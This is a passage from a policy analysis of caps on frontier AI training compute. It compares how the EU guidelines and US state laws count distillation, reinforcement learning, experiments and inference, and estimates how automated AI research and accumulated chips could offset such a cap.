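The definition of a frontier model in New York's original RAISE Act explicitly included models produced through distillation, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The governor negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the amended law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation.

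The European position is less clear than the exclusion suggests, because the Commission also says that when a developer distills its own model, the result can belong to the original model's life cycle. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, takes this to mean that the original model's compute counts, so a small version of a large model is still a general-purpose model if the large one was. The two rules may be compatible if the life-cycle rule determines whether the original model's obligations also apply to the smaller version, while the exclusion governs how training compute is calculated. A threshold can work with that distinction, but a cap needs a single number, which in the ledger would be 5 or 8 depending on the reading.

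Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a teacher model that supplies probabilities during the student's training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher writes reusable text instead, they wouldn't count the compute used to run it either. A developer could therefore get different totals for two forms of distillation that serve the same purpose.

They give a practical reason for leaving out the teacher's training. Nobody knows how to convert the compute spent on a teacher into its contribution to the student. Often only the teacher's developer knows how much compute that training took. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed.

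A teacher can also have several students. If the ledger's developer used its teacher to train three models, it could count all 3 × 10^26 FLOP toward each model's total, or only a third. Counting the full amount is better for a cap on individual models, because every student benefits from the whole teacher. If the developer could divide the teacher's compute, a model's total would fall whenever the developer trained another student.

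Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a different adjustment. Reusing an old model can save up to about 90 percent of the compute, so they would have regulators multiply the compute of a model made this way by up to ten. In the ledger, that could raise the final model's count from 4 × 10^26 FLOP to 4 × 10^27, which the cap wouldn't allow until year 6. This is probably far too harsh for most distillation. In Lu and Liu's experiment, one of the best teachers gave a net gain in compute efficiency of only about 20 percent.

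The definitions also differ on how to count the compute used to train existing weights. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would count the training of all ten, or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, or 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly draws on capabilities the models already have. They say regulators may need to reconsider this rule if developers exploit it. Counting all ten is safer for a cap, but it could overstate how capable the combined model is.

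### Experiments and everything before them

Experiments are the largest category of compute considered here, and existing definitions leave them out. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned experiments, because they see the results as contributing to the field in general.

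The Commission's wording becomes harder to apply when AI systems do the research. If an agent runs an experiment, draws a conclusion and changes the training code, the lesson wasn't learned only by humans. The general rule might then require the developer to count the experiment, even though the same experiment might not count if a person had run it. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much wider definition that would count all the computation that led to a model. On a broad reading, this includes the teacher model, the teacher's own teacher and the experiments behind each.

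Tracing a model's ancestry in this way can still give a finite total. If each year's model learns from the previous year's and takes twice as much compute, the total for the whole line is just under twice the newest model's own compute. Experiments are harder to assign, because one result may improve every model the company trains afterwards. If the ledger's developer divided the compute for both the teacher and the experiments among three models, each would have a total of about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 13 × 10^26.

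At least some developers could supply the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. An overall figure for research would be easier to check than one that assigns each experiment to a particular model.

A wider definition is also not necessarily stricter. Suppose the regulator adopts the widest definition and raises the year-2 limit from 4 to 13 × 10^26 FLOP to allow the ledger's project. The developer could then cut its experiments from 5 to 1 and increase pretraining from 2 to 6. The narrowest definition, with a limit of 2, would have prevented the larger pretraining run but left RL unrestricted. To limit both the final run and the research behind it, the regulator needs a separate limit for each.

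### Which substitutes each definition counts

The table compares four definitions. "Caught" means the definition counts essentially all the compute a substitute uses, "partly" means it counts some, and "missed" means it counts little or none.

| Substitute | Pretraining only | Pretraining and post-training (SB 53, RAISE Act) | EU guidelines | All computation that led to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
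| More inference for users | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Reinforcement learning | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Overtraining a smaller model | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Continuing from old weights | Partly | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Distillation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Caught |
| Private synthetic data | Partly | Partly | Caught | Caught |
| Purchased examples and better filters | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly |
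| Better algorithms | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Research by AI systems | Missed | Missed | Partly | Caught |

For distillation and synthetic data, "partly" usually means that the definition counts training on the material but not all the compute used to produce it. Under the state laws, the total "shall include" certain kinds of training, so a regulator or court could conceivably add others. The table is based on the kinds listed in the laws.

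Even when a definition counts a substitute, it may do little to limit the gain. A developer might use 10^24 FLOP of experiments to discover a better algorithm, then use it to double the efficiency of a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The widest definition would count the experiments, but they would add only 0.25% to the run's compute. Similarly, all the compute used to overtrain a smaller model counts, but the resulting savings in inference compute do not.

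### When some FLOP contribute more than others

All these definitions add up FLOP as if each contributed equally to capability. Epoch AI's main example to the contrary is the step from GPT-4o to o1, which raised scores from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard math problems. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning during the tests, so the training FLOP don't account for all of it.

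A regulator could give RL compute more weight than pretraining compute, but the right weight would keep changing. RL brought large gains when developers used little of it, and Ord's estimates suggest much lower returns now. A weight based on o1 would probably be too high for a developer that already splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL.

The international agreement proposed by MIRI's governance team handles this with separate limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, according to Ruiloba Portilla's summary. If the cap in the running example used the same ratio, it would allow 4 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training in year 2, a fifth of the RL compute in the ledger. A separate post-training limit would restrict the kind of training that has recently brought the fastest gains, without requiring an exact exchange rate. But it would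 require a clear boundary between pretraining and post-training, which developers increasingly blur.

Some compute falls outside the usual categories. Developers train reward models to judge answers during RL, and the Commission excludes that training from its count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited such models, along with a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers also use models to write the tasks, tools and grading rules for RL environments, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. The Commission's general rule might cover this work, but a rule about "synthetic data" doesn't clearly apply to it.

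### Does inference make training limits pointless?

A model can become more capable in use without more training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes an Anthropic model a better programmer by giving it tools and access to files. Tools also raised o3's scores. Caputo writes that the AI Act regulates "models", while the "systems" and "agents" built from them may become a larger source of risk.

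Ord argues that inference scaling could undermine governance based on training compute in two ways. A developer could keep a model below the limit and run it with so much inference that it performs like a much larger one. The developer could also use that inference to produce training data for a better model of the same size, and then repeat the process.

Ruiloba Portilla replied to both arguments in August 2026 as a fellow with MIRI's governance team, though the reply doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. Ruiloba Portilla argues against the first argument that inference has diminishing returns. Ord's worry would be most serious if inference could make a 10^24-FLOP model perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, this would take about 16,000 times as many tokens per task. Benchmark scores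 would almost certainly stop rising long before that.

This is a good reply to the claim that inference makes training limits useless. It is less reassuring about a growth cap, where the gap is only a factor of 4 in year 2 and grows gradually, so smaller increases in inference could make up for much of it in the early years on tasks where inference helps. The data are also too sparse to show whether the exchange rate between training and inference compute is changing, and they come mostly from science, math and other questions whose answers are easy to check.

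Ruiloba Portilla finds the second argument harder to dismiss. The ratio of models' actual size to their compute-optimal size has been falling by about 42% a year, and the cost of running models has fallen quickly. Both trends make it cheaper to generate long solutions for the next model to learn from. Public data can't show whether developers are repeating this process or how much they gain from it.

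A better definition can partly solve the second problem. The state laws count only the compute used to train on the solutions, but the Commission also counts the compute used to generate them if they stay private. Under a cap that used the Commission's definition, each round of the loop would use up some of the developer's allowance. The gains could still be large relative to the compute, but the developer could no longer repeat the process without limit.

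No definition of training compute solves the first problem, because the extra compute comes after training. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference into account anyway. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference can typically reduce the training compute needed about 100-fold, and that in math and programming, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can reduce it 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out of thresholds aimed at model developers, because techniques that use more of it are adopted downstream, but they say combining training and inference compute could still be useful in some contexts.

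A regulator could instead lower the training limit to leave room for what inference might add, as Ruiloba Portilla suggests for thresholds. In the running example, lowering every year's limit tenfold would delay each permitted run by about 3.3 years. That could offset a fixed gain from inference, but the gain would outgrow the adjustment if the developer kept finding better uses for inference every year.

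## Automating AI research with inference while training is capped

Most definitions of training compute leave out the inference that AI systems use when they do research. A developer that reaches the cap could therefore use its chips for AI research itself. The argument that this would undo much of the cap goes like this:

1. Existing models can do part of an AI researcher's job, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
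2. The developer can run many copies of such a model at once.
3. The copies find better algorithms, data, RL tasks and ways to use inference.
4. The developer uses these improvements to train a better model within the same FLOP allowance, and the better model then does more of the research.

In the running example, the cap removes one of the four yearly doublings of effective compute. To restore the old pace, AI systems would have to make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so that it contributes three doublings a year instead of two. That is much less than an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, though most research on this loop is about such an explosion.

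### The number of copies

Suppose a developer has enough hardware to complete the year-0 training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Its chips perform about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A compute-optimal model for that training budget has 913 billion parameters and takes 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same chips could generate about 6 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 127,000 "workers", where a worker is one copy of the model writing 50 tokens a second. With a model a quarter the size, the chips could run about four times as many workers.

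However, chips run much less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. If they ran at 5 percent of their rated speed instead of 30 percent, the number of workers would fall to a sixth. The last row of the table uses a model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second | Workers at training efficiency | Workers at a sixth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
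| 913 billion | 6 million | 127,000 | 21,000 |
| 228 billion | 25 million | 508,000 | 85,000 |
| 49 billion | 118 million | 2.4 million | 390,000 |

Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one Nvidia H100 chip can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. The developer in the example would need around 39,000 H100s, which could run about 390,000 workers by Todd's estimate. That is close to the number in the last row. The close match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but the order of magnitude seems right.

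Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, that would buy at most 575 million tokens, about as many as 130 of these workers write in a day. The 21,000 workers in the first row would therefore write only enough tokens for about 160 researchers spending that much.

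A worker in this sense differs from a human researcher. It can work day and night, but it also has to read files and wait for experiments to finish, and all the copies share the same gaps in knowledge. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes standard economic models for assuming that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More copies therefore help only with the parts of research that one copy can do well.

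### Which parts of research models can do

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

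The company's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often its agents finish the work researchers give them. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the doubling may understate the progress. The figures also exclude work that researchers never hand over.

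METR measures models on a fixed set of tasks instead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

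Choosing good experiments is somewhere in between, since it takes judgment but the results are measurable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

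A model's compute multiplier measures how much less experimental compute it needs than an expert to reach the same result. If the expert uses 20 hours of compute and the model uses 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, including chips, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

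The quality of the final results has improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have mostly become faster at reaching a good solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, most either followed a known recipe or combined known methods. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, though none of the human experts' submissions did either. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, because they rarely repeated experiments.

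The tasks are easier to score than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Each attempt uses at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the year-0 limit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models are good at choosing large experiments.

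It also gives the Researcher a problem to solve, and models seem weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. People would still have to choose most of the research directions, which would limit how many copies of a model they could use productively.

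### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Success on separate tasks doesn't show how much faster research as a whole is going. The best public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

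Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is now responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This means progress can speed up a lot without training runs growing any faster than before. But training runs did keep growing, so Anthropic's experience doesn't show what would happen if a cap slowed that growth.

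Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also found that AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

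Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusions on the points that matter most for a cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regrets that the analysis behind that finding isn't public.

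In a public document in August, Anthropic said only that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

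If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, better algorithms are only one source of progress. In the running example, two of the four doublings a year come from training compute and two from algorithms. Reaching eight a year with two still coming from training compute would require six from algorithms, three times as many as before. Second, researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experimental compute takes nine times as much labor.

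Cotra's own range for this is four to nine times. Because researchers use up easy ideas faster when they work faster, Cotra guesses the current figure is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Such reports deserve caution. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from the Mythos model, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6, which Todd says would speed up progress only 1.2-fold. Cotra's estimate relies on METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI rather than on a survey.

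If the tripled rate of algorithmic progress is real and continues, a capped developer would get six doublings a year from algorithms and one from training compute, for a total of seven. An uncapped developer would get eight, and the total was four before AI sped up the research. The cap would therefore slow progress by only an eighth, and progress would still be 1.75 times as fast as it was before the speedup. This assumes that the law doesn't restrict experiments and that the new methods work as well in smaller runs.

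### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

An automated AI researcher still has to test its ideas, and a test can take thousands of chips for days. A hundred thousand copies of it would spend most of their time waiting on tests unless their labor could replace some of that compute. They could do this by thinking harder about which experiments to run, predicting some results without running anything, and learning more from small tests.

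Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case having too little of one limits what the other can achieve.

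The following hypothetical lab adds labor while its experimental compute stays fixed. Its research output starts at 1, and labor and compute have equal weight.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, this lab would need 2.25 times as much labor if σ is 1 and three times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, no amount of labor would be enough. A moderate bottleneck would therefore let AI systems make up for the cap at first, even though it would rule out an explosion.

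Keeping up that rate is difficult because new ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and colleagues' simple model of research, which produced the two doublings a year, research effort would have to grow eightfold each year to produce three. If experimental compute grows fourfold and σ is 1, labor would have to grow 16-fold a year. That may be possible for a while. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, and one estimate that Tadepalli uses is that better algorithms reduce the inference compute needed for a given score about 3.2-fold a year. Together, these would increase AI labor about 15-fold, if the two figures don't count some of the same improvements. But if σ is below 1, growth in research effort would eventually fall to the growth rate of experimental compute, no matter how many copies the developer ran.

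*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

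But a frontier experiment also takes more compute as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which measures experiments relative to the size of the largest training run:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / compute of a frontier training run

Here x is larger if researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than a full run. Compute got cheaper, but near-frontier experiments got more expensive because training runs grew even faster. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 implies that extra labor would add nothing without extra experiments.

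Neither result is strong evidence. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is a particular problem for the version that depends on that number.

The formula is still useful because it shows how a cap on the largest run would change the bottleneck. In the running example, research compute grows fourfold a year while the largest permitted run only doubles. The number of near-frontier experiments researchers could run would therefore double every year, reaching 32 times its original level in year 5. Without the cap, it wouldn't grow at all. So if a shortage of frontier-scale experiments is holding research back, the cap would gradually ease it.

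Davidson's point that extra labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research is evidence against a tight bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments (σ) is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, extra labor alone can never more than double output. So if Cotra is right that algorithmic progress has sped up by more than that, either σ is higher or experiments have a lower weight. The redacted part of METR's report might help determine which.

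AI systems can also loosen the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. A compute multiplier of 2.3 means that a lab could learn as much from its experiments as if it had 2.3 times as long to run them, so better choices help even if σ is 0. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more inference improves these choices by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. This reduced the experimental compute it needed by a factor of 1.38 but raised total cost by 53 percent. The 95 percent interval for the reduction, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. This is the most direct measurement of inference replacing experiments, and it suggests that inference can replace a modest amount of experimental compute.

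Large budgets may run into another limit. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder called the early results underwhelming on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If agents find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, running ten times as many won't help much. Newer models may have moved the horizon, and Jaffe and Sherburn describe agents as now approaching experts' cost-effectiveness on such tasks.

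### Returns to research

Even if labor can replace experiments, the loop could fade because each discovery makes the next one harder. Researchers measure this by how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, the better algorithms let the same chips do enough extra research to pay for the next, harder improvement, and progress can accelerate with no new chips. Estimates fall on both sides of one:

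| Study | Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Language models | 1.07 |

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI systems must take over new kinds of research tasks fast enough to keep the tasks only people can do from holding everything up. Running existing tasks with less compute can't make up for failing this condition, and new abilities can't replace more efficient inference, because they spread the same chips over more tasks. In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time, and efficiency is the weaker of the two 80 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The model also assumes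 that experimental compute is never the bottleneck, which favors an explosion.

A developer under a training cap doesn't need progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, which is what these studies test. The cap still lets training runs double each year, and the developer can keep buying chips. Even if returns were somewhat below one, which would rule out an explosion, automated researchers could still recover much of the progress lost to the cap.

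### Whether today's base models are good enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the loop might not need better pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, one better at AI research than the best people. That system could most likely build even smarter AIs while pretraining loss stayed at its current level. They also say it's unclear how much further post-training can go without better base models.

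OpenAI's history gives this some support. o3 reasons much better than GPT-4o, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Models have also improved rapidly at choosing experiments, which suggests that research skills can develop quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate they measured into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters. The share of simulations in which better research judgment alone sustains an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that choosing problems, which they didn't test, improves as fast as choosing experiments, and the models used to measure the trend were built on different base models.

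There are good reasons to doubt that a fixed base model is enough. OpenAI's gains from the GPT-4o base shrank, and Khatri and colleagues found that larger models gain more from RL. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that if RL was driving the rapid growth in time horizons, developers could probably keep scaling it up for little more than another year. Time horizons have kept doubling quickly since then, but pretraining also improved sharply in 2026, so this doesn't show what post-training could have done by itself.

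The skills that models still lack are also the hardest to train with RL. A developer can check whether an experiment lowered a model's loss, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Post-training today's base models could plausibly produce a system that runs and optimizes experiments better than any person. It is much less clear that it could choose worthwhile problems, which fully automated research would require.

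The claim matters less under a growth cap than under the fixed limit on pretraining loss that Larsen and colleagues discussed. A growth cap lets the developer pretrain a larger base model every year, and any better algorithms its AI researchers find improve that model further.

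## Chips that accumulate under the cap

A cap on the largest training run doesn't stop developers from buying chips. If their stock of chips grows faster than the permitted run, they build up a hardware overhang, which consists of chips they own but aren't allowed to use for larger training runs. Those chips could allow a sudden jump in capability if the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay on policies that restrict training compute, suggests measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

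### A 32-fold jump

Suppose the capped developer in the running example increases its chips fourfold a year, as fast as uncapped runs grow. By year 5, its chips could complete a run of 1.0 × 10^29 FLOP, but the cap allows only 3.2 × 10^27. If the cap ended then, the developer could immediately make its largest run 32 times as large. An uncapped developer would need two and a half years for the same increase.

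This figure covers only the overhang that the cap adds. Developers already have far more chips than their largest runs need. About 39,000 Nvidia H100s could complete the year-0 run in 100 days, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 44 times as many. Most of a developer's chips run experiments or serve customers. A blog post by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final training run at about 10 percent of total research compute. An uncapped developer could also interrupt its other work for one enormous run, but it rarely has reason to. A developer that has spent years under a cap might do so, and the jump could then be larger than 32-fold.

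### How fast the chips multiply

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's total has grown more slowly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If that rate holds, growth in the world's total will also fall toward 2.5-fold a year.

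| Yearly growth in chips | Basis for the rate | Overhang after five years | Uncapped growth needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Running example | 32-fold | 2.5 years |
| 3.3-fold | World total since 2022 | 12-fold | 2.1 years |
| 2.5-fold | New chips sold since 2024 | 3-fold | 1.2 years |
| 2-fold | Same as the cap | None | None |

The result is very sensitive to the growth rate, and the rate in the running example is at the high end. OpenAI already had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so its share could grow at most another seven- to tenfold.

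### What the chips do in the meantime

Few of these chips would sit idle. Developers could sell more inference, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). They could also run more experiments, which would help them find better algorithms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists two other uses, safety research, some of which takes a lot of compute, and monitoring of models in use.

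None of this removes the overhang, because a developer can reassign the chips when the cap ends. Some uses would even prepare for the jump in training compute. The AI Futures Project, discussing a temporary pause on training, warns that companies might stockpile generated data. In the running example, a compute-optimal run at the year-5 cap needs about 100 trillion tokens, and one 32 times as large needs about 580 trillion. The hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model could generate the other 480 trillion with 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 percent of the compute in the permitted run. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so this might take as much chip time as the permitted run itself. A developer with 32 times the chips it needs could spare the chips, though it is unclear whether so much synthetic text would be useful.

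### Whether developers would keep buying

A cap could also shrink the overhang by making chips a worse investment. AI Impacts describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue and attract investors, and developers spend the money on compute. If a cap slows progress, developers may have less to spend.

Chip spending doesn't have to fall for the cap to add no overhang. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, and chip spending then stays flat. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows about ninefold over the next five years, while the largest permitted training run grows 32-fold. For purchases of computing power to keep doubling each year, spending would have to rise by about 54 percent a year.

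Spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising by about 70 percent a year, but Epoch AI notes that this spending now takes up most of their operating profits. Its growth may therefore slow even without a cap.

A cap would probably have only a modest effect on spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and most of the Claude models it released that year would have fit under the year-0 limit. Customers will evidently pay a great deal for such models. Developers that replace training compute with longer reasoning also need more chips for every answer. A developer that expects the cap to end soon has an extra reason to keep buying chips.

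But a cap would probably change which chips developers buy. They would have less need for hundreds of thousands of tightly connected chips in one place and more for chips that generate text cheaply. A stock of such chips would be harder to use for a single huge training run.

### Algorithms that wait for a larger run

Developers also keep finding better training methods during a cap. An algorithmic overhang is the set of improvements they have discovered but can't yet use at full scale because of a limit.

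The size of the jump in effective compute depends on what the law limits. Under a cap on FLOP, developers can use most new methods immediately in the runs they are allowed, and only methods that need a larger run have to wait. In Davidson's made-up example of a method that helps more at larger scale, this would raise the year-5 jump from 32-fold to 47-fold.

A limit on capability itself would allow a much larger jump when lifted than a cap on training-compute growth would. Suppose a law froze capability for one year while algorithmic efficiency tripled and chips quadrupled. When the freeze ended, a developer could increase effective compute 12-fold. After a year of the cap in the running example, the increase would be only twofold, because the developer would already be using the better algorithms.

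Larsen and colleagues examined a fixed limit on pretraining loss, which is closer to the freeze. They expect a somewhat smaller overhang than from a full freeze, because developers could keep improving post-training. They think a company could quickly return to near its original path if the limit ended or the company broke it. Unused methods could also leak, which would help anyone with enough chips who isn't subject to the limit.

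The AI Futures Project modeled several ways of slowing AI, and Larsen and colleagues say that almost all of them create some overhang. Even a limit on research compute creates some, because companies could move their chips back to research if the limit ended. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent. Without the limit, that company could more than triple its research compute at once.

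### A six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

That is at most 7 percent of the six weeks, probably because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run can start with better methods and later models needn't be late at all. Delaying every AI model adds up to more. In the same model, if companies always waited 14 days before using a new AI model for AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

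A growth cap holds back every large run while it is in force, so the six-week estimate is a poor guide to how much time the cap would gain during that period. The estimate is more relevant to what happens after the cap ends, because it suggests that a developer can recover quickly if its research continued under the cap.

### If the cap ends suddenly

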